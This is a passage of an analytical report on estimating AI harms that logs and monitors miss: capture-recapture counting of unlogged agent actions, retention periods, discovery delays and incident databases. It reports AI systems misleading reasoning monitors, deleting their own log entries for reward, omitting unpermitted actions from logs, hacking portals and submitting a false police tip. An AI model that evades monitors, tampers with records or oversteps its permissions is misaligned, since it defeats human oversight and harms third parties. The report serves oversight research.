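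Repeated attempts may not give a monitor independent chances to catch a harm. In the worst incident, the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository while writing in its reasoning that the environment was only a simulation. New monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact missed the incident when Anthropic later showed them the transcript, because the same reasoning misled them. Other safeguards, which block actions as they happen, would have caught it. But reasoning that misleads a monitor once may well mislead it ten times, and the chance of missing all ten attempts could then be nearer 70% than 3%.

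Some activity may also have gone unmonitored. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents after the incidents. An absence of alarms before then was therefore evidence only about the monitored use, so n was smaller than the total amount of use.

METR had raised similar doubts in March about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but pointed to minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed and suspected there was more. It would have been less confident in its assessment of the risk if the model had not already been in public use. Public use gives many more people a chance to notice problems, and they do not share the blind spots of the company's monitors.

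METR's reason for thinking the risk low seems the stronger of the two, because a model that is unable to carry out a catastrophe poses little risk even if nobody is watching. That reason will weaken as models improve, and more will then depend on how sensitive the monitoring is. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, doubts that anyone can yet measure this well. She argues that the field has no settled methods for it and that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify, and she wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of the underlying evidence. For monitoring, the most useful figures would be the share of activity covered and the number of planted sabotage attempts caught. With those, an outsider could calculate a limit like 3/(ns) and argue about whether the planted attempts were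 hard enough.

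## Counting missing events from overlapping logs

Even a perfect detector misses events that were never recorded or whose records are gone. A provider can usually count its chat conversations, including those it did not log, but it may not know how many actions its agents took. Those actions can pass through several pieces of software, each with its own log and its own ways of losing entries, and often there is no separate count of the actions. But if several incomplete logs cover the same actions, the overlap between them can give a rough estimate of how many actions are missing from all of them.

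### Why an unaltered log can be incomplete

Developers often protect audit logs with a hash chain. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of data, and changing the data changes the code. Every entry in a hash chain includes the hash of the entry before it, so anyone who edits or removes an old entry breaks the links that follow. Removing the newest entries shortens the chain without breaking any links, because no later entry refers to them.

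Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, deliberately made a log lose entries without failing verification. The system in the experiment approves or refuses each action an agent proposes, and stores its decision in a hash chain before replying. In 70 runs, most of them with a deliberate fault such as a crashed database or a full disk, every decision that a client received was in the chain. Shaw then changed one setting, so that the database confirmed each entry slightly before writing it to disk, and crashed the database in five more runs. Seven decisions that clients had already received were lost, at least one in each run, but all five chains still passed verification. If one of those decisions had approved a refund, the money would have been paid and an auditor would have found no record of who authorised it.

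A log can also contain more entries than there were actions. In the 70 runs, the chains held 287 decisions that never reached the client and 4,548 that arrived after the client's two-second deadline. A client that acts only when it receives a decision on time would not have carried out these actions, so counting the entries would overstate what the agent did.

Better cryptography would not reveal missing entries. Zhao (2026) proves this in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* by comparing possible histories that leave the same records. Suppose an agent's log contains two emails, both sent with permission. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent a third without permission and left it out of the log. The entries and their signatures are identical either way, so nobody who reads only this log can tell which happened.

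Exposing the omission requires a second record that the agent does not write. In a hypothetical case from Zhao, a company's mail gateway shows four emails with attachments from the agent's account, while the agent's signed log contains three and passes every check. The agent may have sent the fourth email by another route, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao also cites an experiment with 28 omissions and fabrications in a log kept by an agent's own software. A hash chain flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

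*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) guarantees the integrity of the events its recorder receives but lists completeness as a non-goal.

### Numbering every action

The simplest way to find missing entries is to number every action before its record can be lost. If the last number in a log is 500 and the log has 480 entries, then 20 are missing. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorization system for agents that numbers its entries this way and reports any gaps. When the retention period ends, the system erases the content of old entries but keeps the numbered rows, so the entries can still be counted.

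The newest entries are again the weak point. If the last 20 of 500 entries disappear, the log ends at 480 and has no gap. The sequence numbers in Shaw's chains had no gaps after any crash, because the database had lost the newest numbers along with the newest entries. An outside party that regularly stored the latest number could detect the loss.

An action also gets no number if it never passes through the counter, as when an agent runs a command directly on a server instead of through the company's gateway. If several programs launch agents without sharing a counter, no single number gives the total.

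### Estimating a total from two lists

Suppose an agent spends a day editing customer records and sending messages. Its telemetry contains 400 actions but misses others because of an outage. A second, end-state record contains 300 actions. It was made by comparing the company's systems before and after the agent's work and listing the messages sent, so it misses changes that the agent later undid or overwrote. The two records have 240 actions in common.

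The end-state record therefore holds 240 of the 400 actions in the telemetry, or 60%. If it also holds 60% of the actions that the telemetry missed, then it holds 60% of all actions. Its 300 actions are 60% of 500, so the agent took about 500 actions. In general,

estimated total = (number in list A × number in list B) / number in both.

The two lists together contain 400 + 300 − 240 = 460 different actions, which leaves 40 in neither. The same number follows directly from the 160 actions found only in the telemetry and the 60 found only in the end state, since 160 × 60 / 240 = 40.

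Biologists developed this method, capture-recapture, to count animals. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see what share of a later catch is marked. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) traces the two-list formula to work by Petersen in 1896.

The formula is unreliable when the overlap is small, because the overlap is in the denominator. In 1951 Douglas Chapman proposed a correction that adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result:

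estimated total = (A + 1)(B + 1) / (both + 1) − 1.

The adjusted formula barely changes the estimate for the agent's 500 actions, giving 499.8. For lists of 10 and 8 events with 2 in common, it lowers the estimate from 40 to 32. It also gives an estimate when the lists share no events, a case where the original formula would divide by zero, but that estimate deserves little trust.

Sampling error is modest in the agent example, where the usual 95% interval around Chapman's estimate runs from about 482 to 518. The interval covers only chance variation in which actions each record caught, under the assumption that the two records miss actions independently.

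### When the lists are related

The estimate of 40 missing actions depends on the end state holding 60% of the actions that the telemetry missed. Nobody can check this, because the actions in neither list are part of that group. Suppose there are x of them. Among actions in the telemetry, the odds of also being in the end state are 240 to 160. Among actions that the telemetry missed, the odds are 60 to x. Dividing one by the other gives the odds ratio:

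odds ratio = (240 / 160) / (60 / x) = x / 40.

So the missing number is 40 times the odds ratio. Independence means an odds ratio of 1.

| Odds ratio | Share of telemetry's missed actions that the end state holds | Actions in neither list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 20 | 480 |
| 1 | 60% | 40 | 500 |
| 1.5 | 50% | 60 | 520 |
| 3 | 33% | 120 | 580 |

Every row fits the two lists perfectly, because the rows differ only in a number that nobody observed. Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020) use this relationship to set bounds in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*. An analyst who can defend an odds ratio between 1 and 3 may conclude that the total lies between 500 and 580, before allowing for sampling error.

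Lists are often correlated because some events are easier to notice than others. The invented provider could treat its detector and its users' complaints as two lists of harmful conversations. Suppose half of the 7,000 harmful conversations in its logs are blatant and half are subtle. The detector catches 90% of the blatant ones and 70% of the subtle ones, 5,600 in all. Users report 20% of the blatant ones and 4% of the subtle ones, 840 in all, and 728 conversations are in both lists. The formula gives a total of about 6,460, which is too low. Although neither list influences the other, blatant conversations are more likely to appear in both, so the overlap is larger than it would be if all harmful conversations were equally easy to notice.

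If reviewers could sort the conversations into blatant and subtle, the provider could apply the formula to each group separately and recover 3,500 for each. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (Dulce Rubio and Kennedy, 2024) describes this kind of grouping as one of the two main ways to justify an estimate. Grouping works only if the groups capture everything that makes the lists related, much as reweighting by customer type works only if the types explain which traffic goes unlogged.

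No grouping would extend the estimate to conversations under zero data retention (ZDR) if the detector never examines them and reviewers have no text to check a complaint against. Capture-recapture can count events missing from every list only if those events had some chance of being listed.

### Three lists and the log-linear model

The other common approach is to add lists. With three lists, analysts can measure some of the dependence between them. For example, Sun and colleagues reanalysed a study of people who inject drugs in Brussels that used three lists: a fieldwork survey, the records of two treatment centres and the records of a crisis centre. Together, the lists contained 306 different people.

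Among people known to the crisis centre, 27 were in both the fieldwork survey and the treatment records, 29 only in the survey, 13 only in the treatment records and 21 in neither. The odds ratio between the survey and the treatment records in this group is therefore (27 × 21) / (29 × 13), or about 1.5. Among people unknown to the crisis centre, 24 were in both lists, 89 only in the survey and 103 only in the treatment records. If the two lists were independent in this second group, 89 × 103 / 24, or about 382 people, would be missing from all three lists. If the odds ratio were 1.5, as in the first group, 574 people would be missing and the total would be 880.

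Statisticians usually do this calculation with a log-linear model, in which the logarithm of the expected number of people in each combination of lists is a sum of terms. With three lists there are eight combinations, including absence from all of them, and eight terms: a constant, one for each list, one for each pair of lists, and one for all three together. Only seven of the counts are observed, so the analyst has to fix one term, and usually sets the three-way term to zero. This is equivalent to assuming that the odds ratio between any two lists is the same for people on the third list as for people not on it.

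The assumption can't be tested because the odds ratio outside the third list depends on how many people nobody saw. It also has a large effect on the estimate. Analysts who also set some of the pairwise terms to zero can get estimates from 370 to 880 from the same 306 people. A model that gives 688 fits the data about as well as the one that gives 880. In simulations by Sun and colleagues, when analysts chose the model with the best score on a standard criterion, their 95% intervals contained the truth at most about 80% of the time.

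The data can sometimes show that two lists are not independent. Using only the fieldwork survey and the crisis centre's records, the two-list formula estimates 272 people, fewer than the 306 already on the lists, so those two lists must be strongly related. But two lists can pass this check without being independent.

*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) uses four lists that recorded 4,400 civilian deaths in the Kosovo war between March and June 1999. Assuming that two of the lists, both from interviews with refugees, were independent gives an estimate of 9,691 deaths. Setting the highest-order term of the four-list model to zero gives 16,941. The independence assumption is easier to defend, because the two organisations interviewed in similar places and did not deliberately seek or avoid each other's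 witnesses. But one of them chose regions partly from reports of abuses, which could have put the same deaths in both lists. If the odds ratio between those lists were about 1.4, the lower estimate would rise to 12,942. The paper recommends publishing no estimate when nobody can justify an assumption from how the lists were made.

A lower bound may be easier to defend than an estimate. Anne Chao proposed one in 1987 that uses only the numbers of events found once and twice. If many events are in just one list, many others are probably in none. With three lists,

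missing events ≥ (number in exactly one list)² / (3 × number in exactly two lists).

In Brussels, 213 people were on only one list and 66 were on two, so Chao's bound gives at least 229 people missing from every list and a total of at least 535. It is a lower bound because it allows some people to be harder to find than others. It assumes that being on one list doesn't make a person less likely to be on another, and that a given person is equally likely to appear on each list. The crisis centre's list was only about half as long as the others, which tends to push the result up. The only certain minimum is therefore the 306 people on the lists.

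### Theodoro's simulations with AI agents

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) applied the method to AI agents' logs in five studies. Theodoro knew of no earlier attempt to do so. A separate program counted every action, so the estimates could be compared with the true totals. Theodoro chose the main estimator and the pass mark for each study in advance. The pass mark was at least 90% coverage, where coverage is the share of trials in which the 95% interval contained the true number of actions.

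In the first four studies, agents worked through queues of support tickets while three records captured their actions: a trace from the software running the agents, the log of a gateway that their calls passed through, and a record of the end state. In simulations, Theodoro deleted entries from these complete records and tried to estimate the original total.

The first two studies matched records by what each action had done. On tickets about customers and orders, coverage was 94.0% in the planned test and 89.3% when Theodoro repeated the simulation with 30 fresh sets of random losses. On tickets about computer infrastructure, it was 30.0%. This matching lowered coverage because different actions with the same effect looked like one action recorded in two logs, which created a false overlap. With exact identifiers, coverage was about 95% on both kinds of ticket.

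In the third study, the agent could also run a script that performed many operations in one call, and it took 86% of its 1,283 actions this way. The trace and the gateway log each stored one entry for the whole script. Coverage was 75.9%, compared with 94.6% for agents without the script tool. The estimator reported missing actions in 99.5% of trials with the tool and in every trial without it, so these reports could not show that a whole type of action had gone unrecorded.

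In the fourth study, each scripted action had its own entry, but when a log lost entries from a script, it lost all of them together. Coverage was 46.9%, compared with 95.2% when the same entries disappeared one at a time. With a second model, it was 33.5%. When a prompt told the agent how the counting worked and asked it to cause an undercount, coverage was 61.0%, but Theodoro considers this a weak test of deliberate evasion.

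After the planned tests, Theodoro simulated other kinds of loss and compared the three-log estimate with one from a sequence counter at the gateway, corrected for losses at the end of the log.

| Simulated loss | Coverage of overlap estimate | Coverage of sequence counter |
|---|---|---|
| Each record disappears independently | 95% | 94% |
| A fifth more loss for actions the end state can't show | 25% | 95% |
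| Twelve consecutive actions disappear together | 57% | 0% |
| All three logs share a loss rate that varies by session | 19% | 48% |
| 5% of actions bypass the gateway | 93% | 0.2% |

The counter is the better choice when it counts every action and records disappear one at a time, partly because its intervals are about a third narrower. The overlap estimate works far better when actions bypass the gateway, because other logs can still record them.

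Many of the overlap estimate's failures leave its output looking normal. In another series of simulations, coverage fell to 18.7% when loss was a fifth higher for actions that can't be seen in the end state, yet the intervals were barely wider than usual. Coverage fell to 55.9% when loss occurred in blocks of twelve. Widening the interval to reflect differences between sessions raised coverage under block loss to 95.2%, but it did not fix the failure that occurred when all three logs shared a loss rate.

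### The live test

The fifth study caused real losses of records instead of simulating them. Two programs replayed recorded agent sessions without sharing a counter. One sent its calls through a gateway and the other sent them directly to the tools. Both programs wrote telemetry about the calls they made, the receiving side kept access logs, and another record captured the end state. The telemetry and the access logs each passed through a relay, a program that forwards records to storage. In the main condition, Theodoro shut down both relays at once for 15 to 45 seconds and let the software lose whatever records it would ordinarily lose.

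Each run had between 316 and 353 actions, and on average 6.8% of them were in no log. The estimator treated the telemetry and the access logs as a single list, because the same outage affected both, and compared that list with the end state using the same calculation as in the example with 400 and 300 actions. The interval was wider when sessions differed more than chance would explain.

Theodoro planned 300 runs in this condition and excluded 23 because of faults such as late calls. The interval contained the true count in 269 of the remaining 277 runs (97%). The study passed because the lower end of the uncertainty range around that figure, 94.4%, met the pass mark.

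Counting the 23 excluded runs as failures gives 269 of 300, or 90%, with an uncertainty range from 85.7% to 92.6%. By that count, the study did not show that coverage reaches the mark. This is a worst case, like assuming that every unlogged conversation was harmful, but here there is evidence against the assumption. The test laptop's power log links most of the exclusions to the machine sleeping or running on a low battery. Twenty of the excluded runs also left complete records, and the interval was right in 19 of them. Counting those 19 as successes gives 288 of 300. Theodoro calculated this figure after seeing the results, but it is probably the best guide to how the method performed on this system.

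The estimates were also fairly precise. Half were within four actions of the truth, and a typical interval was 32 actions wide. In 223 of the 277 runs, the estimate was closer to the truth than a count based on gaps in request numbers. The gap count did not use the end state, so this comparison reflects differences in information as well as method. Chapman's formula gave equally accurate estimates, but its ordinary interval contained the true value in only 250 runs.

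The method failed almost completely without the end-state record. When it used only the telemetry and the access logs, its interval contained the true count in 10 of the 277 runs, and its estimate was on average 54 actions too low. Both logs had lost records in the same outages, so the remaining records matched closely and little appeared to be missing.

The end state worked well because it was nearly independent of the outages. It showed 59.6% of the actions that both other logs had lost and 60.4% of the rest. This was partly because the sessions started at different times, so each outage hit some near their beginning and others near their end. The end state showed 44% of actions from the first fifth of a session but 81% from the last fifth, since an agent has less time to overwrite its later work. If the sessions had all started together, an outage could have removed mostly early actions,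 and the estimate would have been too low.

### Six conditions and the limits of the evidence

Theodoro concludes that the estimate is reliable only under six conditions:

1. No trusted counter covers every action. If one does, its last number is the answer.
2. Records of the same action match exactly, through an identifier that the model can't write.
3. At least two logs have a separate entry for each action on every route the agent can take, and no log loses a batch of entries as a unit.
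4. One record is of a different kind from the others, as the end state is from telemetry.
5. The actions that the other logs lose together are as likely as any others to appear in that record.
6. The interval allows for losses in blocks.

Analysts have to check these conditions by reviewing how a system works, because an estimate can look normal even when a condition fails. The fifth condition is the hardest to establish. The live test met it on average, but nobody had designed the losses to violate it, and a company's own agents may do different work from those in the test.

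The evidence for the method comes from one author's tests on one laptop. Theodoro, who works on a commercial AI gateway, chose the tasks, and settled on the estimator after a pilot on the same system. The code and data are public, so others can check the analysis. Each live run lasted about two minutes and had a single outage. The agents were recordings, so they could not react to failures. The 300 runs also reused the same 216 sessions. If runs that share sessions have closely related results, even the 277 retained runs may be too few to show that coverage reaches 90%.

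The live test also had no adversary, and this limitation matters most for estimating harm. Theodoro cites a 2026 paper by Qin and colleagues in which agents deleted entries from their own traces when asked, and sometimes unasked, when doing so raised their reward. An agent that deletes the record of an action and then reverses its visible effects would remove the evidence from both the telemetry and the end state. That would violate the fifth condition for the actions an investigator most wants to count.

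Even an accurate total would not show how many of the missing actions were harmful. If 5 of the 460 recorded actions in the earlier example caused harm, and another 40 actions are missing from every log, the number of harmful actions could be from 5 to 45.

### Unreported public incidents

The same method is hard to apply to AI incidents that no public database contains. An analyst could compare the entries in several databases and estimate how many incidents all of them missed, but databases that draw on news reports tend to miss the same incidents.

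Suppose AI systems cause 1,000 incidents in a year and newspapers report 200 of them. Two databases each include a random half of the reported incidents, so each has 100, and 50 are in both. The formula gives 100 × 100 / 50 = 200, which is the correct number of reported incidents but leaves out the other 800. The odds ratio between the databases is 17, far higher than an analyst would consider after looking only at how the databases' editors choose stories. If the editors also copied from each other and the overlap rose to 80, the estimate would fall to 125.

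Epidemiologists have long had this problem. Sun and colleagues quote Ernest Hook and Ronald Regal's general observation that cases found by one source are more likely than other cases to turn up in another, which makes estimates too low. A second list that does not depend on journalists, such as court filings, insurance claims or hospital records, would help, but it would still favour serious incidents, as newspapers do. Cancer researchers who compare death certificates with hospital records face the same bias, because severe cases are more likely to appear in both.

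An estimate from two news-based databases could still serve as a rough lower bound. In the example, the estimate of 200 is closer to the truth than the 150 incidents that the databases together contain. But this works only if the analyst recognises when two entries describe the same incident, which can be hard because databases may use different dates, names and definitions. Missing 10 of the 50 matches would raise the estimate from 200 to 250. Missing 41 would raise it above 1,000, and it would no longer be a lower bound.

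## What short retention does to harm estimates

Even a complete log is useless to an investigator if the provider deletes it before anyone knows there is something to look for. The time between an event and the moment someone notices it is the discovery delay. If a company deletes its logs after a fixed retention period, then

share of incidents whose logs still exist at discovery = share of delays shorter than the retention period.

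### An average delay of 45 days

Suppose an undiscovered incident has the same chance of coming to light each day, however old it is. The delay between incident and discovery then follows an exponential distribution. If the average delay is m days and logs are kept for T days, the share of incidents discovered before their logs are deleted is 1 − e^(−T/m). With an average delay of 45 days, that share is 49% under a 30-day rule and 98% under a 180-day rule. If people eventually discovered all 7,000 harmful conversations in the invented provider's logs, the company could still look up about 3,400 of them under the 30-day rule and 6,900 under the 180-day rule.

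Suppose an analyst at the company checks whether 30 days is long enough by measuring how long the incidents with logs took to discover. This leaves out every incident that took longer than 30 days, because its logs are gone. The average for the remaining incidents is about 13 days, which makes 30 days seem ample. Statisticians call this right truncation, meaning that a case enters the data only if its value falls below some limit.

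The average among surviving cases is a poor guide to the true one, as the same formula shows for other delays.

| True average delay | Incidents whose logs survive 30 days | Average delay among those incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 95% | 8.4 days |
| 20 days | 78% | 11.4 days |
| 45 days | 49% | 13.4 days |
| 90 days | 28% | 14.2 days |
| 450 days | 6% | 14.8 days |

When most delays are long, the few under 30 days are spread almost evenly between 0 and 30, so their average approaches 15 days. With 100 surviving cases, chance could move the observed average by about 1.7 days either way. An observed average of 13.4 days could therefore come from a true average of 22 days or of several years.

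The company can avoid this mistake with little effort by listing every incident it learns about, even if the log is gone, and recording when the incident happened and when it was discovered. A fraud victim's bank statement, for example, may show when the fraud happened. The list doesn't help with incidents that can only be found by searching the logs, because the company can't discover them once the logs are deleted.

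### Correcting for reporting delay

Epidemiologists have a similar problem because doctors report some cases long after diagnosis. The most recent weeks of an epidemic always look milder than they were. The usual correction estimates how quickly reports arrive and scales up the recent counts. Suppose a provider that keeps its logs for a long time has these figures at the end of March:

| Month of incident | Found in the same month | Found one month later | Found two months later | Found so far |
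|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 50 | 25 | 15 | 90 |
| February | 60 | 30 | not yet known | 90 |
| March | 40 | not yet known | not yet known | 40 |

Incidents appear to have fallen by more than half in March. To correct for delays in discovery, the analyst starts with the longest delay, two months, and works backwards. Only January's incidents have had time to be found two months later. Of its 90 incidents, 15 were found then, so five-sixths were found sooner. Of the 165 January and February incidents found in the month they occurred or the next, 110, or two-thirds, were found in the month they occurred. The provider can therefore expect to find two-thirds of five-sixths, or five-ninths, of a month's incidents in the month they occur.

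March's 40 incidents are therefore about five-ninths of an eventual 72, and February's 90 are five-sixths of an eventual 108. By these estimates, incidents fell by a third in March, rather than by more than half as in the raw counts. Stephen Lagakos and colleagues published a general version of this backwards calculation in 1988, applying it to data on people who developed AIDS after blood transfusions.

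The correction assumes that delays stay the same. If the provider had improved its detector in March, the 40 incidents might be nearly all there were. The correction also leaves out incidents that take more than two months to find or are never found, so January's total of 90 is too low by an unknown amount.

Epidemiologists can reduce part of this problem by waiting. By December, January's cases will have had 11 months to turn up. Waiting doesn't help a company that deletes its logs after 30 days and studies only cases with logs, because the longest delay in its data will always be 30 days. The company could learn from those cases that half of the delays under 30 days are under 12.5 days, but not what share of all delays is under 30 days, which it needs to know to judge its retention period. Fitting an exponential curve would produce an estimate, but the estimate would depend heavily on the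 choice of curve.

### Slow campaigns

Many harms continue over time. If someone runs a fraud for 120 days and the provider notices on the last day, logs kept for 30 days cover the final quarter of the fraud. If the provider notices 20 days after the fraud ends, the logs cover only its last 10 days, or a twelfth of it.

Multiplying the visible victims by 4 or 12 would give the right total only if the fraud had run at a constant pace, and frauds often start small. The surviving records begin 30 days before discovery, so an analyst may mistake the earliest record for the start of the fraud. The lost records may also have included the most useful evidence, such as how the person got access.

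Early warning signs can look unimportant when they occur. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs in the weeks before its agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tracing such a breach requires logs from weeks when nothing seemed wrong.

### What an archive of flagged conversations leaves out

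Keeping flagged conversations longer than the rest, as Anthropic does, preserves only the misuse that the detector catches. If the invented provider kept flagged conversations for two years and deleted the rest after 30 days, it would keep the 5,600 harmful conversations its detector catches in a month but lose the 1,400 it misses.

If the company builds a better detector a year later and runs it on the archive, it can remove false alarms but can't find cases the old detector missed, so the old detector will seem to have caught everything. A new kind of misuse will also seem to have begun about a month before the company learned to detect it, because no older examples survive.

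Keeping a random sample of unflagged conversations would reduce both errors. A 1% sample of a month's logs would contain about 70,000 conversations, including about 14 of the misses. Fourteen is too few for a precise estimate but enough to show that misses exist. But the company would be keeping the private conversations of tens of thousands of people whom nobody suspects of anything.

### The false police tip and the Medicare portal

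Two incidents from 2026 have unusually well-documented dates. Both happened during the companies' own testing and training, and when each company discovered its incident, it still had enough information to reconstruct what had happened.

On the night of July 18, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It had been inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the company discovered this 72 days later, on September 28, and told the police on October 7. Anthropic could still quote the tip and the model's instructions, which prohibited logging in and making purchases but not submitting forms.

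Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police also had a record of the tip, which they found in the website's files, marked as spam, after Anthropic notified them. It was written as if by someone who had seen a person matching a description near the scene. Nothing in the wording pointed to an AI model, so the police record alone would probably never have revealed an AI incident.

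The other case began on June 18, when an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the agent reached both public and non-public files. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI found the intrusion about eight weeks later, in mid-August, while reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity after the Hugging Face breach. It told the government on September 10, in an email to a public inbox. The email described how the model had made the server run its instructions and named an affected page, so OpenAI's records were still fairly detailed. OpenAI apologised for its handling of the case in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

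The Philadelphia police complained of a two-month delay "in detecting and reporting" the tip. Detection took 72 days and reporting took nine. OpenAI took about eight weeks to detect its case and almost four more to report it. Reporting deadlines usually start when a company learns of an incident, so they would shorten only the reporting time, which was the smaller part of both delays.

Anthropic's break-ins during cybersecurity tests took even longer to find. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress told the company that the earliest incident then known happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which dated from January.

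| Incident | Date | Found by the company | Discovery delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | about 7 months |
| Earliest break-in known to Congress | April | late July | about 3 months |
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | June 18 | mid-August | about 8 weeks |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | July 18 | September 28 | 72 days |

All four delays are longer than 30 days, but their average would be a poor estimate of the typical delay. Incidents that a company catches within an hour rarely make the news. At least three of these four were also found by searching old records, so they could not have been on the list if the companies had deleted those records quickly. Companies usually keep logs of customers' conversations for a much shorter time, so a later search might find no trace of an incident there.

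The delays also depended on when someone decided to look. According to the letter, Anthropic began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. If Anthropic had kept its test records for only 30 days, the review would have reached back only to June 23 and missed the April break-in. The exponential example assumes that every incident has a steady daily chance of discovery, but here the chance was low for months and then jumped for all the old incidents at once. When discovery happens this way, a retention period has to cover the time between thorough searches, and companies don't know in advance when the next disclosure will prompt a search.

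### The 2025 preservation order

In the New York Times copyright case, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI on May 13, 2025 to suspend its scheduled deletion of logs. The order covered consumer versions of ChatGPT and ordinary developer traffic, but not ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or customers with zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI usually kept deleted chats for no more than 30 days, so the order came too late for most chats deleted before mid-April.

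OpenAI objected that the order broke its promises to users, who had deleted chats believing they would disappear. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that conversations with an AI should be protected like those with a lawyer or a doctor. Some users tried to intervene in the case, and one described the order as a mass surveillance programme. Wang rejected this because the order required a private company to preserve evidence for a lawsuit and did not give the government access to it. The obligation to keep new chats ended that September, but the chats already saved under it remained in storage.

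The privacy dispute continued over a different set of logs. Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed. OpenAI argued that almost all of them had nothing to do with the case, but a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The court considered it sufficient protection to remove names and limit who could see the chats.

Running the same detector over deleted and undeleted chats would show whether people disproportionately delete the harmful ones, which is normally impossible to observe. The order preserved the deleted chats, but OpenAI held them separately, for legal purposes only, so researchers could not make this comparison. Because the order was announced, people with something to hide could also have moved to services it did not cover, which might have made the deleted chats from those months look less harmful than usual.

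### Discovery delays in cybersecurity

Security firms have for years measured dwell time, the number of days an intruder is in a network before anyone notices. Mandiant, a firm owned by Google, put the median at 11 days for the intrusions it investigated in 2024, down from 416 days in 2011. The 2024 median was 10 days when the victim's own staff found the intruder and 26 days when an outside party told the victim.

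If detection delays were exponentially distributed, 30-day logs would cover 85% of intrusions when the median delay was 11 days, but only 55% when it was 26 days. The longer delay is probably the better comparison for harms such as fraud, which a provider may hear about only from a victim or the police.

Cybersecurity rules require much longer retention than the medians suggest. The payment card industry's security standard requires companies to keep audit logs for at least 12 months, with the latest three months ready for immediate analysis. A 2021 White House memorandum told US federal agencies to keep most security logs for 12 months in active storage and another 18 in cheaper archives. The EU's AI Act sets a minimum of six months for logs of high-risk AI systems.

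Long retention periods make sense because the worst intrusions often take the longest to discover. The attackers who compromised the software company SolarWinds entered its network in September 2019, and the public learned of the attack in December 2020. In 2023, Microsoft investigated how Chinese hackers had obtained a key that let them read US officials' email. It suspected a leak that began with a system crash in April 2021, but it could not confirm this because its logs from that period had expired. The US Cyber Safety Review Board concluded in 2024 that Microsoft still did not know how the hackers got the key.

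Dwell times may themselves be underestimates, for the same reason that the analyst with 30-day logs was misled. Investigators date an intrusion from the earliest trace they can find. If the victim kept only a month of logs, an intruder who arrived a year ago may seem to have arrived last month.

Security logs are only partly comparable to chat logs. Most record connections, logins and commands, and a year of those reveals much less about a person than a year of conversations about their health or marriage. Metadata and records of agents' actions are closer to what security teams already keep, so the case for keeping them for a year is stronger than the case for keeping everyone's chats that long.

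## From reported incidents to rates of harm

People without access to logs usually start from harms that have become public. Many of these are collected in the crowdsourced AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Both provide counts, but neither contains the data needed to turn a count into a rate, such as harms per million conversations. That also requires knowing how much people used the systems and what share of the harms was reported.

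### Where the entries come from

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes how both databases get their entries. AIID depends on volunteers, who mostly send in news articles. It had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors, and its human editors had recorded 1,460 incidents. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read rather than searching for incidents, so the database partly reflects the reading habits of a small group of people.

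The OECD monitor is automated. Language models classify clusters of articles from a news-tracking service as incidents, hazards that could plausibly have led to incidents, or neither. It held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. That is six times as many incident entries as AIID, but the entries include duplicates and articles about general trends. The software groups articles over only four days, so a report on a lawsuit months later can create a second entry for the same event. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025, they found 77 matching entries, of which three cases were left after they removed duplicates and trend pieces.

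A harm must pass six steps to enter either database. Someone must notice it and recognise that AI was involved, a record must survive and reach someone who reports it, and the database must pick up the report and accept it as an incident. If half of the remaining harms passed each step, only one in 64 would be included.

Some harms are far more likely to reach incident databases than others. A chatbot that gives an American user a shocking answer may spread across social media within hours. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English could hurt many more people and never be recorded, because no single victim can see the pattern. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that databases built on media coverage over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. A ranking of companies by number of entries would therefore partly reflect how closely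 journalists watch them.

### What a rise in reports can mean

Suppose use of a chatbot doubles in a year and harm per use stays the same, but press interest raises the share of harms that people report from 2% to 3%. Reports triple (2 × 1.5 = 3), just as they would if harm per use had tripled while use and the reporting rate stayed the same.

The share of incidents that gets reported probably changes, and it may rise or fall. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which compares incident counts with usage for insurers, describes two opposing effects in AIID. As AI spreads, public attention brings in more reports, but individual failures also become routine and stop being news, which leads to under-reporting. The paper suggests that under-reporting is probably much the larger effect.

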